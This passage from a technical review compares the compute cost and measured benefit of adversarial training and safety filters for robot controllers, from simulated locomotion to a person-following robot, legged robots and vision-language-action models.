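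On Ant, WocaR was faster than SA-PPO only because it stopped earlier. It took 1.16 hours per million steps, 30% more than SA-PPO, which is plausible given that it adds a critic and a 50-step search. Stopping the other methods early would also save time, but the resulting controllers would be less robust. PA-ATLA's lowest reward on Ant was 1,765 after 7.5 million steps, compared with 2,986 after its full training run.

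The step counts for ATLA and PA-ATLA probably leave out the steps used to train the adversary. On Ant, they equal the count for SA-PPO, which trains no adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues count exactly twice as many steps for ATLA, 10 million on Hopper and 20 million on Ant.

Ant has ten times as many state variables as Hopper, but the training time per million steps hardly changed for WocaR, rose by 14% for ATLA and fell for SA-PPO. The policies are small networks, so extra inputs add little computation. Total training time is longer on Ant because the controller needs more steps to learn to walk.

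These hours are for a single training run, and reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs. Liang and colleagues trained 30 controllers per method and reported ones with middling performance. Thirty WocaR runs would take 69 GPU-hours on Hopper and 261 on Ant.

### Hardening against disturbed actions

Nie and colleagues' OA-PPO and OA-TD3 apply the idea behind WocaR to disturbed motor commands. The calculation is simpler than WocaR's because the attacker can reach any command within ε of the intended one, so training needs no bounds on the policy network. A PGD search of 15 to 20 steps finds the command that the extra critic rates worst. TD3 stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly.

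| Robot and algorithm | Standard training | Hardened, same number of steps | Hardened, stopped at the standard nominal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PPO | 1.60 h | 3.05 h | 1.48 h |
| Ant, PPO | 1.75 h | 3.20 h | 2.35 h |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 1.87 h | 5.41 h | 2.70 h |
| Hopper, TD3 | 2.10 h | 5.48 h | 2.31 h |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 2.10 h | 5.52 h | 2.35 h |

For the same number of steps, the overhead factor is 1.8 to 1.9 with PPO and 2.6 to 2.9 with TD3. Counting passes as for an image classifier would give a factor of 11 to 14 for a search of this length. The measured factor is much lower because the search runs only through the critic, while the simulator and the ordinary updates take as long as before. Nie and colleagues still attribute most of the extra time to the PGD search, which is hard to run in parallel.

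The last column looks better because the hardened controllers learned faster per environment step. On Walker2d, OA-PPO matched the nominal reward of standard PPO after 978,000 steps instead of 2 million. But this was the only one of the five cases in which the hardened controller took less time than the standard one. The timings also do not show how robust the controllers were when they reached that reward. An engineer who stops training once nominal performance looks good may lose some of the protection.

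With full training, OA-PPO earned a higher reward on Walker2d than standard PPO, both nominally (4,705 compared with 4,324) and under the strongest attack (1,936 compared with 1,319). Training against action adversaries therefore does not have to reduce nominal performance, although that attack relied on a critic rather than on a separately trained adversary policy.

### Reusing old experience

PPO discards its data after each update, so it needs many environment steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 store their data and reuse it. ATLA does not work well with reused data because its adversary has to learn from runs of the current controller, and the stored runs come from older ones.

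The VALT methods of Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the problem by deriving the attack from the controller's own critic. Whatever the controller loses, the attacker gains, so the attacker's value function is the controller's with the sign reversed, and there is no need to learn it separately. In the version called VALT-SOFT, the adversary picks a false observation s̃ with probability

$$\nu(\tilde s\mid s)\;\propto\;p(\tilde s\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha\big)$$

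where p is uniform random noise within the budget and V is the value the controller can expect if it acts on s̃ in state s. A large α gives almost random noise, and a small α concentrates on the worst case. The engineer can thus choose a point between randomisation and a full attack. This turned out to matter on Ant, where training only on attacked observations made the controller too pessimistic to learn. An even mix of clean and attacked observations generally worked well.

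Nakanishi and colleagues compared VALT with the earlier methods under nine kinds of attack. SAC-PPO, which they built for the comparison, trains a SAC controller against a PPO adversary.

| Method | Hopper: steps (millions) | Hopper: reward without attack | Hopper: lowest under attack | Ant: steps (millions) | Ant: reward without attack | Ant: lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 | 3,018 | 871 | 10 | 5,628 | −404 |
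| SA-PPO | 5 | 3,617 | 1,528 | 10 | 5,543 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 10 | 3,484 | 1,806 | 20 | 5,433 | 2,408 |
| WocaR | 2 | 3,689 | 1,575 | 10 | 5,501 | −637 |
| Standard SAC | 0.5 | 3,199 | 2,979 | 3 | 6,583 | −1,953 |
| SAC-PPO | 5.5 | 3,359 | 3,198 | 13 | 6,351 | −354 |
| VALT-SOFT | 0.5 | 3,228 | 2,986 | 3 | 6,719 | 2,757 |

The adversary in SAC-PPO used 5 million steps on Hopper, ten times as many as the controller, while VALT-SOFT needed no separate steps for an adversary. But switching the base algorithm from PPO to SAC improved robustness on Hopper more than adversarial training did. Standard SAC was about as robust as VALT-SOFT and far more robust than any of the PPO controllers.

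On Ant, standard SAC failed badly under attack, but VALT-SOFT did not. SA-PPO did better still but took more than three times as many steps. It uses the same kind of penalty as the controller that scored −1,296 in Liang and colleagues' tests, so implementation details can matter as much as the choice of method.

VALT can also severely reduce performance when there is no attack. On HalfCheetah, a second version, VALT-EPS, raised the lowest reward under attack from −51 to 4,647, but its reward without an attack was 6,027, compared with 10,985 for standard SAC.

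Training on fewer environment steps can still take longer. In Nie and colleagues' timings on Walker2d, standard TD3 took 1.87 hours for 1 million steps and standard PPO took 1.60 hours for 2 million, so each TD3 step took 2.3 times as long. Algorithms that reuse experience, such as TD3, do more computation per step. They suit slow simulators and physical robots, where steps are slow to collect.

### Certified training for discrete choices

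Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as pushing a cart left or right. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train such controllers so that randomised smoothing can give a better guarantee. A reference network learns the task from noisy observations. The main network copies the reference network's choices, while a penalty widens the gap in predicted reward between the best action and the runner-up, so that it takes more noise to change the decision.

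On Nvidia H100 GPUs, training a controller with CAMP to balance a pole on a cart took 0.98 hours, compared with 0.47 for plain training on noisy observations. A highway-driving task took 13.8 hours instead of 7.0, and the video game Pong took 27.9 instead of 12.7. In another game, Bank Heist, the difference was only 2%. The timings include validation, which CAMP ran much more often in the games, so the extra validation may account for part of the doubling in Pong.

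The guarantee covers a budget τ for the entire run:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{t}\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\;\le\;\tau$$

An attacker who spreads the budget τ evenly over T steps can make a change of length τ/√T at each step. For the pole-balancing task, where T is 200, a budget of 1.0 allows a change of 0.07 per step. The same guarantee therefore covers a smaller change per step as runs get longer.

Certification requires 10,000 runs with noisy observations. For the pole-balancing task, that is up to 2 million environment steps, four times the 500,000 allowed for training. This would hardly be practical on a physical machine. If each run lasted ten seconds, 10,000 runs would take about 28 hours, not counting resets.

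### Reweighting runs already recorded

Adversarial importance sampling (Advis) estimates the worst case with neither an adversary nor an extra critic. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, start from the same bounds on the policy's output as SA-PPO. From these they construct a worst-case policy, π^wc, that gives good actions the lowest probability an attack could cause and bad actions the highest. They then reweight the rewards that the ordinary policy earned:

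$$\hat J(\pi^{\text{wc}})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i),\qquad \rho(\tau)=\prod_{k}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

Here τ_i is a recorded run, R(τ_i) is its total reward, and π_old is the policy that produced it. A run that would be twice as likely under attack gets twice the weight.

The weakness of this method is that each run's weight is a product over many steps. If an attack makes each action only 10% less likely, the weight falls to 0.5% after 50 steps, and the estimate then depends on a few unusual runs. Andam and colleagues therefore calculate the weights over short stretches, raise the attack budget slowly during training and use more stable versions of the estimate. Short stretches make training steadier, but they also limit how many steps ahead the method can account for.

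### Simulator time, attack gradients and adversary updates

Andam and colleagues also timed data collection and optimisation separately for each method on HalfCheetah. The table gives these times as multiples of the total time for standard PPO.

| Method | Total | Data collection | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Advis | 1.42 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| SA-PPO | 1.86 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
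| RADIAL | 2.03 | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| WocaR | 2.11 | 0.32 | 1.78 |
| ATLA | 2.14 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| PA-ATLA | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |

The first column of figures gives the overhead factor, which is approximate because the set-ups cannot have been identical. Standard PPO and SA-PPO both ran for 2 million steps, but data collection took a third less time for standard PPO.

The differences between rows show how much time each part of the inner attack adds. ATLA spends twice as long on data collection as SA-PPO because the adversary needs its own runs. Its optimisation takes almost twice as long as that of standard PPO because it updates two policies. PA-ATLA adds another 1.75 to data collection, probably for computing the FGSM gradient at every environment step. That increase alone is longer than an entire standard training run. In SA-PPO, computing the bounds accounts for about 0.5 of the extra 0.86.

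A GPU can simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once, which makes environment steps very cheap. If a share *f* of training time goes to the simulator, removing it speeds up training by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

For SA-PPO on HalfCheetah, *f* is about 0.17, so even a simulator that took no time would make training only 1.2 times faster. ATLA training would be 1.4 times faster. Standard training would speed up too, so the overhead factor would change little, from 2.1 to 1.9 for ATLA and from 1.9 to 2.0 for SA-PPO.

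Parallel simulation removes the bottleneck when the simulator takes up most of the training time, for example when it has to render camera images or solve a detailed model of a chemical process. With *f* = 0.9, training could become ten times faster, and the extra runs for an adversary policy would add little time. Parallel simulation would not shorten the gradient searches in OA-PPO and WocaR, because each step depends on the one before.

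Running more simulators can also speed up optimisation. Advis normally uses five in parallel, but the row in the table is for a version that used two, with batches close in size to those of the other methods. With five simulators and larger batches, its total fell from 1.42 to 0.74, below standard PPO. Most of this reduction came from optimisation, since larger batches mean fewer updates. Standard PPO might well gain from larger batches too, so the result does not mean that hardening a controller takes no extra time.

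### The cost of testing

A hardened controller may look robust only because the test attack was weak. The strongest attacks are learned policies, so a serious test has to train new ones against the finished controller. For each of two types of learned attack, Liang and colleagues trained 100 adversaries and reported the lowest reward that any of them caused. If each of these 200 adversaries needs as many environment steps as standard training on Hopper, testing one controller takes 400 million steps, 200 times as many as training it with WocaR.

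Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per controller. Based on their settings, training all of these attackers takes about 4.2 billion environment steps, roughly 2,000 times the 2 million used to train each controller. Testing six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or nearly a year on one processor core, not counting the search for good training settings.

They needed so many adversaries because the best settings for an adversary, such as its learning rate, depend on the controller. When they trained 432 adversaries of one type against each of six defences, the settings of the strongest 5% overlapped little from one defence to another. A team therefore cannot find a strong adversary once and reuse it for every new controller.

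Stronger tests changed the ranking of the methods. WocaR's lowest reward on HalfCheetah was 4,269 in Liang and colleagues' original tests, 1,566 in those of Nakanishi and colleagues, and −89 in those of Andam and colleagues. The last figure is only partly a fair measure of WocaR, because Andam and colleagues left out its smoothness penalty to judge the rest of the method separately. Nakanishi and colleagues kept the penalty and still measured a much lower reward than Liang and colleagues did. ATLA also did badly in the latest tests, but 2 million training steps may have been too few for it.

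Advis had the highest worst-case reward on all three robots in that comparison, with some loss of nominal performance. On Hopper, its reward was 1,569 under the worst attack and 2,600 without one, compared with 1,129 and 3,555 for SA-PPO. An operator who expects attacks to be rare could reasonably prefer SA-PPO.

Averages over attackers can mislead, just as a small test can. One controller in the experiments had the best mean and median reward but failed completely against a few attackers. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting both the lowest reward and the average over the worst few per cent of attackers.

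A small set of attackers is still useful for screening. Andam and colleagues used 20 randomly chosen adversaries to discard weak candidates before running the full test on the rest. For one type of attack, they also tried replacing the full grid of settings with 7 to 56 random ones. As the number of settings rose, the strongest attacks came closer in strength to those from the full grid, but none exceeded them. A test that takes little compute can therefore show that a controller is fragile, but passing it is weak evidence that the controller is safe.

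## Tests on physical robots and in driving simulation: what performance is lost

In 2021, Lechner and colleagues built a person-following robot that worked best with ordinary training. Some adversarially trained networks switched the robot on or off at the wrong moment, and others could not steer it around boxes or along a narrow hallway. But false laser readings could make the ordinary network steer the robot towards an obstacle, and the adversarially trained ones resisted this attack. Researchers later got better results by training legged robots against simulated pushes.

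### The robot and its safety requirements

The robot has four wheels, a camera and a laser rangefinder, and it follows a person at a distance of about a metre. Its software has two modes, idle and active, and the gesture network switches between them. In active mode, the laser network turns each scan of 541 distances into one of seven decisions: stay, or move forwards or backwards, either straight or to one side.

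The researchers hardened the gesture network with FGSM, using attack budgets of one and two brightness steps. For the laser network, they used a more general method that they call safety-domain training. A safety domain D is any set of inputs for which the engineer specifies an acceptable output z. With n training examples and k domains, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde x\in D_j}L(\theta,\tilde x,z_j)$$

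where λ sets the weight of the safety requirement. If each domain is a small neighbourhood around a training example and the first term is left out, this becomes ordinary adversarial training.

Each domain for the laser network contains scans showing something within 20 centimetres of the robot's front. For these scans, the acceptable outputs are to stay or move backwards. Lechner and colleagues used interval bound propagation, so the guarantee covers every scan in the domains. They trained one network without a safety requirement and three with increasingly strict requirements, then used each network to drive the robot through seven scenarios.

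| Safety level | Scans that must not lead to forward motion | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | none | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | three neighbouring rays under 20 cm, the rest anywhere up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | one ray under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | one ray under 20 cm, the rest up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The hardened level 1 network's two failures in seven could be due to chance. If it and the standard network were equally good, there would be a 23% chance that both failures were the level 1 network's. However, the level 2 network failed in the same two scenarios, the boxes and the hallway, and also at a gate. The level 3 network could not even follow a person across open floor.

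Levels 2 and 3 differ only in how far the other rays may reach, yet accuracy fell by 20 points. A likely reason is that the level 3 network has to react to a single short ray whatever distances from zero to four metres the other 540 measure, and interval bounds become loose when inputs vary that much. By comparison, an image attack of two brightness steps in either direction covers less than 2% of each pixel's range.

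The standard network passed every scenario, but the researchers found a scan that made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The networks at levels 1 to 3 are immune to such scans. An engineer could get much the same protection without retraining by adding a few lines of code that block forward motion whenever a front ray reads less than 20 centimetres. Neither method helps if an attacker can make the obstacle disappear from the scan.

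### Errors in reading gestures

For the gesture network, Lechner and colleagues counted mistakes that switched the robot on or off without a command.

| Attack budget in training | Accuracy on attacked training images | Clean validation accuracy | Wrong mode changes in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 step | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 steps | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

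When trained with a perturbation budget of two, the robot made at least one wrong change in every scenario, including four when it was supposed to stay idle. With a budget of one, it did as well as the standard version, even though its validation accuracy was almost six percentage points lower.

The network with 18 errors had also failed to become robust. It classified only 32.5% of attacked training images correctly, whereas always predicting "idle" would have scored about 45%. To avoid overfitting on 1,825 images, Lechner and colleagues had retrained only the last few layers of a network that already recognised everyday objects. The earlier layers, where small pixel changes first take effect, could not adapt. This result is therefore evidence that adversarial training that uses little compute can fail on a small dataset, but it does not show how much performance a robust gesture network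 would lose.

### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

Lechner and colleagues argue that hardening affects where a network makes mistakes as well as how many it makes. They distinguish three types of error, using a threshold η for the loss:

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above η, while all its close neighbours are below it. The robot might misread one camera frame and read the next correctly.
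- A systematic error is a loss above η on all the data, for example when a steering network always turns too far left.
- A conditional error is an average loss above η in one region of inputs and below η everywhere else.

They classed the gesture mistakes as transient because the mistakes occurred in all seven scenarios. If that is right, the robot could avoid many of them by waiting until several frames agree. But they counted mode changes and did not check whether neighbouring frames were correct. The laser network's mistakes were conditional. At levels 1 and 2, it failed only when the robot was moving forwards, where ordinary scans come close to the edge of the safety domains.

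The paper also gives a theorem that hardening tends to cause conditional errors. Training stops once the worst loss in any safety domain is at most δ, so the average loss inside the domains is also at most δ. The theorem assumes that the training loss is at least δ and that new data are no easier than the training data. The average loss outside the domains is then at least δ, so it is at least as high as the average loss inside.

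The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion. The theorem compares two regions of inputs for the same network, so it does not show that the network would have made fewer mistakes with standard training. The proof also requires the ordinary part of the loss to be at least δ, but the stated assumption requires this only of the total loss. With δ = 0.1 and λ = 1, an ordinary loss of 0.02 and an average worst-case loss of 0.08 would satisfy the stated assumption but not the condition required by the proof.

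The theorem is even less informative about attacks on pixels, where each training image lies inside its own domain and so its loss cannot exceed δ. The average loss can then reach δ only if every image has a loss of exactly δ, which would not happen in practice.

The claim that errors gather near the edges of the domains also assumes that distant training examples do not affect each other and that retraining a network leaves its errors roughly unchanged. Both assumptions are doubtful, because a network uses the same weights for all inputs, and when the team later retrained hardened laser networks from different random starts, the networks' accuracy typically varied by two to five points. The argument that adversarial training is not ready for robots therefore depends on the experiments.

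### Simulated driving

In 2022, Lechner and colleagues trained 456 models to test whether newer methods changed their conclusion. They tried larger networks, vision transformers (which split an image into patches and process them as a sequence), smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation.

In the driving task, a network estimates the curvature of the road from a camera image of 160 by 48 pixels. The team trained versions of it on recordings of a human driver in summer and winter, with attack budgets from zero to eight brightness steps. Each version then drove 400 times in a simulator, 100 times each in summer, winter and autumn, and at night. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

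Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. At the larger attack budgets, no network drove safely. A convolutional network with 7.7 million parameters and a vision transformer with 2 million performed better than the baseline with 440,000, while smoother activation functions made driving worse. The adversarially trained networks had more trouble at night and especially in autumn, both of which were missing from the training data. Adversarial training had not made them better at handling unfamiliar conditions in general.

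These runs measure how much performance hardening loses in ordinary driving. They included no attacks, so they cannot show how many crashes the hardened networks would have prevented under attack.

### Larger gesture networks and adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the network's weights as well as its inputs during training:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v\in V}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta,\;y_i)$$

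Here v is a small change to the weights and V is the set of changes allowed. A training step first attacks the images, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights, removes the shift and uses that gradient for the ordinary update. This favours weights that still work well after small changes, which helps the network on new images. If v is found in a single step, the method adds about as much arithmetic as one standard training step. For a ten-step image attack, the counted overhead factor would rise from 7.7 to 8.7.

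The team retrained all layers of each gesture network this time. They measured robust accuracy on validation images, using a multi-step version of FGSM that could change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels. They measured test accuracy on 459 new, unattacked images. Because the two measurements use different images, robust accuracy can be higher than test accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Training | Robust accuracy | Test accuracy |
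|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24 million | standard | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | 24 million | budget 2 | 55.3% | 76.0% |
| ResNet50 | 24 million | budget 8, AWP | 47.6% | 41.4% |
| ViT-Small | 22 million | standard | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| ViT-Small | 22 million | budget 8, AWP | 61.4% | 66.6% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | budget 8, AWP | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| ViT-Large | 304 million | standard | 20.8% | 85.9% |
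| ViT-Large | 304 million | budget 8 | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| ViT-Large | 304 million | budget 8, AWP | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Some heavily hardened networks had stopped distinguishing gestures. Two larger ResNets trained with a budget of eight scored about 42% on the test and 44% under attack. "Idle" accounts for 41% of the test images and about 45% of the original dataset, so a network that labeled every image "idle" would score about the same, and the 44% doesn't show useful robustness.

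The result for ViT-Large with AWP is the strongest evidence against the "not ready" conclusion. It scored three points higher on the clean test than the same network with standard training, a difference within the variation between runs. Compared with ViT-Small, the best standard network, its clean accuracy was about five points lower and its robust accuracy was 89 points higher. If all mistakes were equally harmful, it would do less harm than ViT-Small once an attacker altered more than about 5.5% of the images. An attacker can choose the most dangerous moment, so the real threshold may be lower.

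Lechner and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss of nominal accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. This conclusion fits the driving runs better than it fits the results for ViT-Large with AWP. There are still reasons to be cautious about this network. It was the best of 42 combinations of network and training, and the team did not test it with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack. It also makes nearly twice as many mistakes on clean images as ViT-Small, and because it is 14 times as large, it needs roughly 14 times the computation for each camera frame.

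The team did not run this network on the robot either. Based on the 2021 tests, they judged that the robot needs a validation accuracy above 90%, which would put this network near the limit. But those tests covered only three gesture networks. One with 92.8% accuracy worked well and one with 71.9% did not, so the minimum accuracy needed could be anywhere between those two figures.

### Wider laser networks

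The last experiment of 2022 tested whether widening the laser network from 360,000 parameters to as many as 5.7 million would recover the accuracy it had lost, as the law of robustness suggested.

At safety level 2, this raised validation accuracy from 76.3% to 78.5%, a gain smaller than the typical variation between runs. At level 3, it rose from 51.8% to 53.9%. Without a safety requirement, the widest network reached 85.2%. No certified network passed 80%, the accuracy the team considered necessary for the robot, although several came within 1.5 points.

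Certified training ran for 2,000 epochs instead of 20, and each step required about three times as much arithmetic because it also processed a batch of safety domains, so total computation rose by a factor of around 300. The job is still small in absolute terms. With 2,705 scans in batches of 64, 2,000 epochs take about 85,000 steps, less than a tenth of the 900,000 that each driving network needed. For this robot, computation is a smaller obstacle than the loss of accuracy from certified training.

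### Safety filters trained against an adversary

A safety filter leaves the ordinary controller unchanged. It checks each action the controller proposes and switches to a fallback policy if the action could lead to a fall or collision. The fallback policy is trained adversarially, so the ordinary controller does not need to be robust itself.

For simple machines, engineers can calculate the best fallback on a grid that covers every possible state. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) did this for a simulated car with five state variables, using a grid of about 91 million values, or about 39 per variable. A walking robot with 36 state variables would need about 10⁵⁷ values at the same spacing.

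ISAACS replaces the grid with neural networks. The fallback policy and an adversary policy act together in a simulator, and a critic learns the smallest safety margin that lies ahead, such as the closest the car will come to an obstacle. Its training target is

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,g'+\gamma\,\min\{g',\,Q(x',u',d')\}$$

where g′ is the margin in the next state x′, Q is the critic's estimate for that state after control action u′ and disturbance d′, and γ is slightly below 1. If the next margin is 0.4 metres and the critic expects it to shrink to 0.1 later, γ = 0.99 gives a target of 0.103. A reward added up over the whole run could hide one near-collision, but a minimum cannot.

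The controller learns to raise the critic's estimate and the adversary learns to lower it. The adversary updates more often so that it can keep up with changes in the controller. The method keeps a ranking of earlier adversaries and draws from it for new runs, to stop the controller from specialising against one opponent. Both policies and the critic learn from the same recorded steps. If the policies were trained in turn, each would need separate runs, which would roughly double the data needed.

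Hsu and colleagues compared three filters on a simulated small car, using 395 starting states from which the ordinary controller would have failed. Each run applied the exact worst-case disturbance from the grid. A filter that relied on the critic's estimate kept the car safe in 94% of runs, and one that simulated a single run against the learned adversary did so in 99%. The third filter computed every position the car could reach under any allowed disturbance. It kept the car safe in 100% of runs when it computed 50 steps ahead, but it intervened more often. Computing every reachable position would be much harder for a legged robot.

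### Tugging tests on legged robots

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, tested the single-run approach on two four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. While the robot walks, its filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, with the learned adversary pushing the simulated robot throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the filter allows the action.

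In training, the adversary could push the torso with up to 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. In the physical tests, people tugged the robots, or the S40 crossed irregular ground it had not trained on. The critic filter in the table uses the critic's estimate instead of a simulated run.

| Runs without a fall | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | Basic walking policy | Manufacturer's policy |
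|---|---|---|---|---|
| S40, tugs | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not tested |
| S40, irregular ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | not tested |
| Go2, tugs | 8 of 10 | not tested | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With the filter, the S40 withstood 53 of 56 tugs, including 33 of the 35 that were no more than 10% above the training limit. On the Go2, the filter failed only at forces more than twice that limit. The basic walking policy is a weak comparison, since some tugs of about 15 newtons made the Go2 fall when using it. The filter succeeded in only one more run out of ten than the manufacturer's own policy. Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody can repeat a human tug exactly, so small differences mean little.

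The gameplay filter made the S40 more stable but slower. On irregular ground, successful runs took 2.5 times as long with the filter as with the walking policy alone, and the filter intervened in 19% of time steps. The robot also has to run a physics simulation whenever it operates.

The adversarially trained fallback withstood tugs of 100 to 150 newtons, depending on direction, while one trained with random disturbances (domain randomisation) withstood 43 to 72. A simple controller that held a fixed stance withstood the most, at 140 to 174 newtons, but it cannot walk or recover from an awkward position. The learned fallback is useful because it brings a moving robot into that stance.

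Human tugs are also a weaker test than a trained adversary. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against the finished filter and played 1,000 games. The robot stayed safe in 3% of them, compared with 84% to 89% under random forces. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on the filter alone where a failure would be catastrophic, because they cannot guarantee that the learned adversary finds the worst disturbance.

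### Training cost and later filters

When a controller and an adversary learn together, each keeps adapting to the other, and training may never converge. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) address this in *MAGICS* by making the critic account for how both policies will respond to its updates. They prove that training converges if it starts close enough to a solution. With the full calculation, each gradient step takes about 10.5 times as much computation as in the ordinary method, but an approximation reduces this to 1.8 times.

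Wang and colleagues trained both MAGICS and ISAACS policies for a Go2 robot for 1.5 million steps. Several methods needed 2 million steps for Hopper, a simulated robot with only 11 state variables, although the tasks and algorithms differ. In a 25-second tugging test, the MAGICS policy withstood a peak force above 120 newtons, while the ISAACS policy fell under a weaker tug. Wang and colleagues do not say how many trials they ran, so this physical comparison is weaker evidence than Nguyen and colleagues' sets of ten runs.

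Researchers have since applied the approach to harder movements. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 has to jump a 25-centimetre gap, land safely and stay upright. In simulation, a trained adversary pushes its torso with up to 30 newtons, and the researchers also tested the filter on the physical robot. An earlier type of filter often got the robot across but did not protect it after landing. The new filter covers the landing as well and had a higher success rate. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses MAGICS to train filters for competing robots, separately from training the robots to win.

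### Why pushes and pixel changes give different results

The worst push is much easier to search for than the worst change to a camera image, because a push takes only a few numbers to describe. Simulators can also supply millions of examples of a robot being pushed, whereas the person-following robot's networks each had fewer than 3,000 training examples.

The robot can also detect a push, because its joint and motion sensors still give correct readings, and the controller can stop the body from tipping over the next few steps. An altered image, by contrast, corrupts the information the network needs for its decision, and one wrong output can be enough to start the robot.

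Training a legged robot against pushes, slips and uneven ground can improve its everyday performance, because the robot meets them in its ordinary work. Pixel patterns designed to fool one particular network hardly ever occur by accident, so training against them doesn't have this benefit.

The results differ partly because researchers ran the tests under different conditions. Lechner and colleagues measured how much performance robots lose to hardening in driving and person-following when there is no attacker. The tugging tests showed how much hardening helps when a robot is disturbed. The S40 took longer to cross irregular ground, which suggests that its filter would compare less well in a test of ordinary speed.

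The legged-robot results do not overturn the 2021 conclusion about perception. Nguyen and colleagues assume the robot knows its own position and motion accurately, and the MAGICS controller uses no camera. A robot with either filter might stay upright when pulled but still mistake an altered stop gesture for a command to start.

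## Large pretrained robot models: adversarial fine-tuning

Lechner and colleagues' robot used separate small networks for gestures and steering. A vision-language-action model handles perception and control in a single network, often with billions of parameters, and takes instructions in ordinary language. Researchers usually harden a model of this size by adversarial fine-tuning, which means training it further on attacked inputs after it has learned its tasks.

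### From camera image to action

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes the three usual parts of a vision-language-action model. A visual encoder divides the camera image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A language encoder turns the words of the instruction into embeddings. A large vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, then processes all the embeddings together and produces an action, such as a small movement of a robot's hand.

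OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outputs its actions as tokens. An action with seven components takes seven tokens, which the model produces one after another. π0, another widely studied model, starts from random numbers and refines them into a series of movements over several denoising steps.

Ordinary training avoids most of this repetition. The recording already contains the correct action, so OpenVLA can train on all seven tokens in one pass and π0 can train on a single denoising step. An attack on the training loss can do the same, but an attack on the action the robot would actually take has to generate that action in full at every attack step. With ten denoising steps and ten attack steps, the part of the model that produces actions needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes per update.

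Even this covers only one decision, whereas the worst attack on a controller is planned over a whole run. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) searched in simulation for the fixed lighting that most impaired a robot model. One search took 4 to 14 hours on one GPU, too long to run at every training step.

### An estimate for 7 billion parameters

The following estimate covers the simpler attack on the training loss. It assumes that:

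- the language model has 7 billion parameters and the visual encoder 0.6 billion
- each example has 300 tokens, 256 of them from the camera image
- a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token
- training runs for 50,000 steps with 16 examples each, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments
- the GPU sustains 200 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100.

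One forward pass through the language model then takes 2 × 7 billion × 300 = 4.2 trillion operations. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), listed in the table, is a common way to save memory. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

| Trained part | Attack steps | Operations per example | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0 | 12.6 trillion | 14 |
| All weights | 10 | 96.6 trillion | 107 |
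| LoRA matrices | 0 | 8.4 trillion | 9 |
| LoRA matrices | 10 | 92.4 trillion | 103 |
| Visual encoder only | 1 | 2.8 trillion | 3 |

Adversarial fine-tuning takes 7.7 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning when all weights are trained, the same ratio as for an image classifier. With LoRA the ratio rises to 11, because ordinary fine-tuning no longer computes most of the weight gradients, while the attack needs as much compute as before.

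Memory is a separate problem. Training all the weights with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Training also stores activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. For a model with 32 layers, 4,096 values per token and 34 bytes stored per value in each layer, activations take about 1.3 gigabytes per example, or 21 for a batch of 16. The total of 133 gigabytes exceeds the 80 available on one H100. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports training all parts of a similar model together on 256 GPUs with 96 gigabytes each, and each GPU handled only four examples at a time.

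The attack adds little to peak memory because the computer can discard each attack step's activations before starting the next. Engineers often train only the last part of a model so that the backward pass can stop there. Adversarial training loses this saving because the attack requires the gradient at the camera image, so the backward pass must go through every layer. With LoRA, the weights take about 14 gigabytes and the whole job fits on one GPU, so time is the main constraint.

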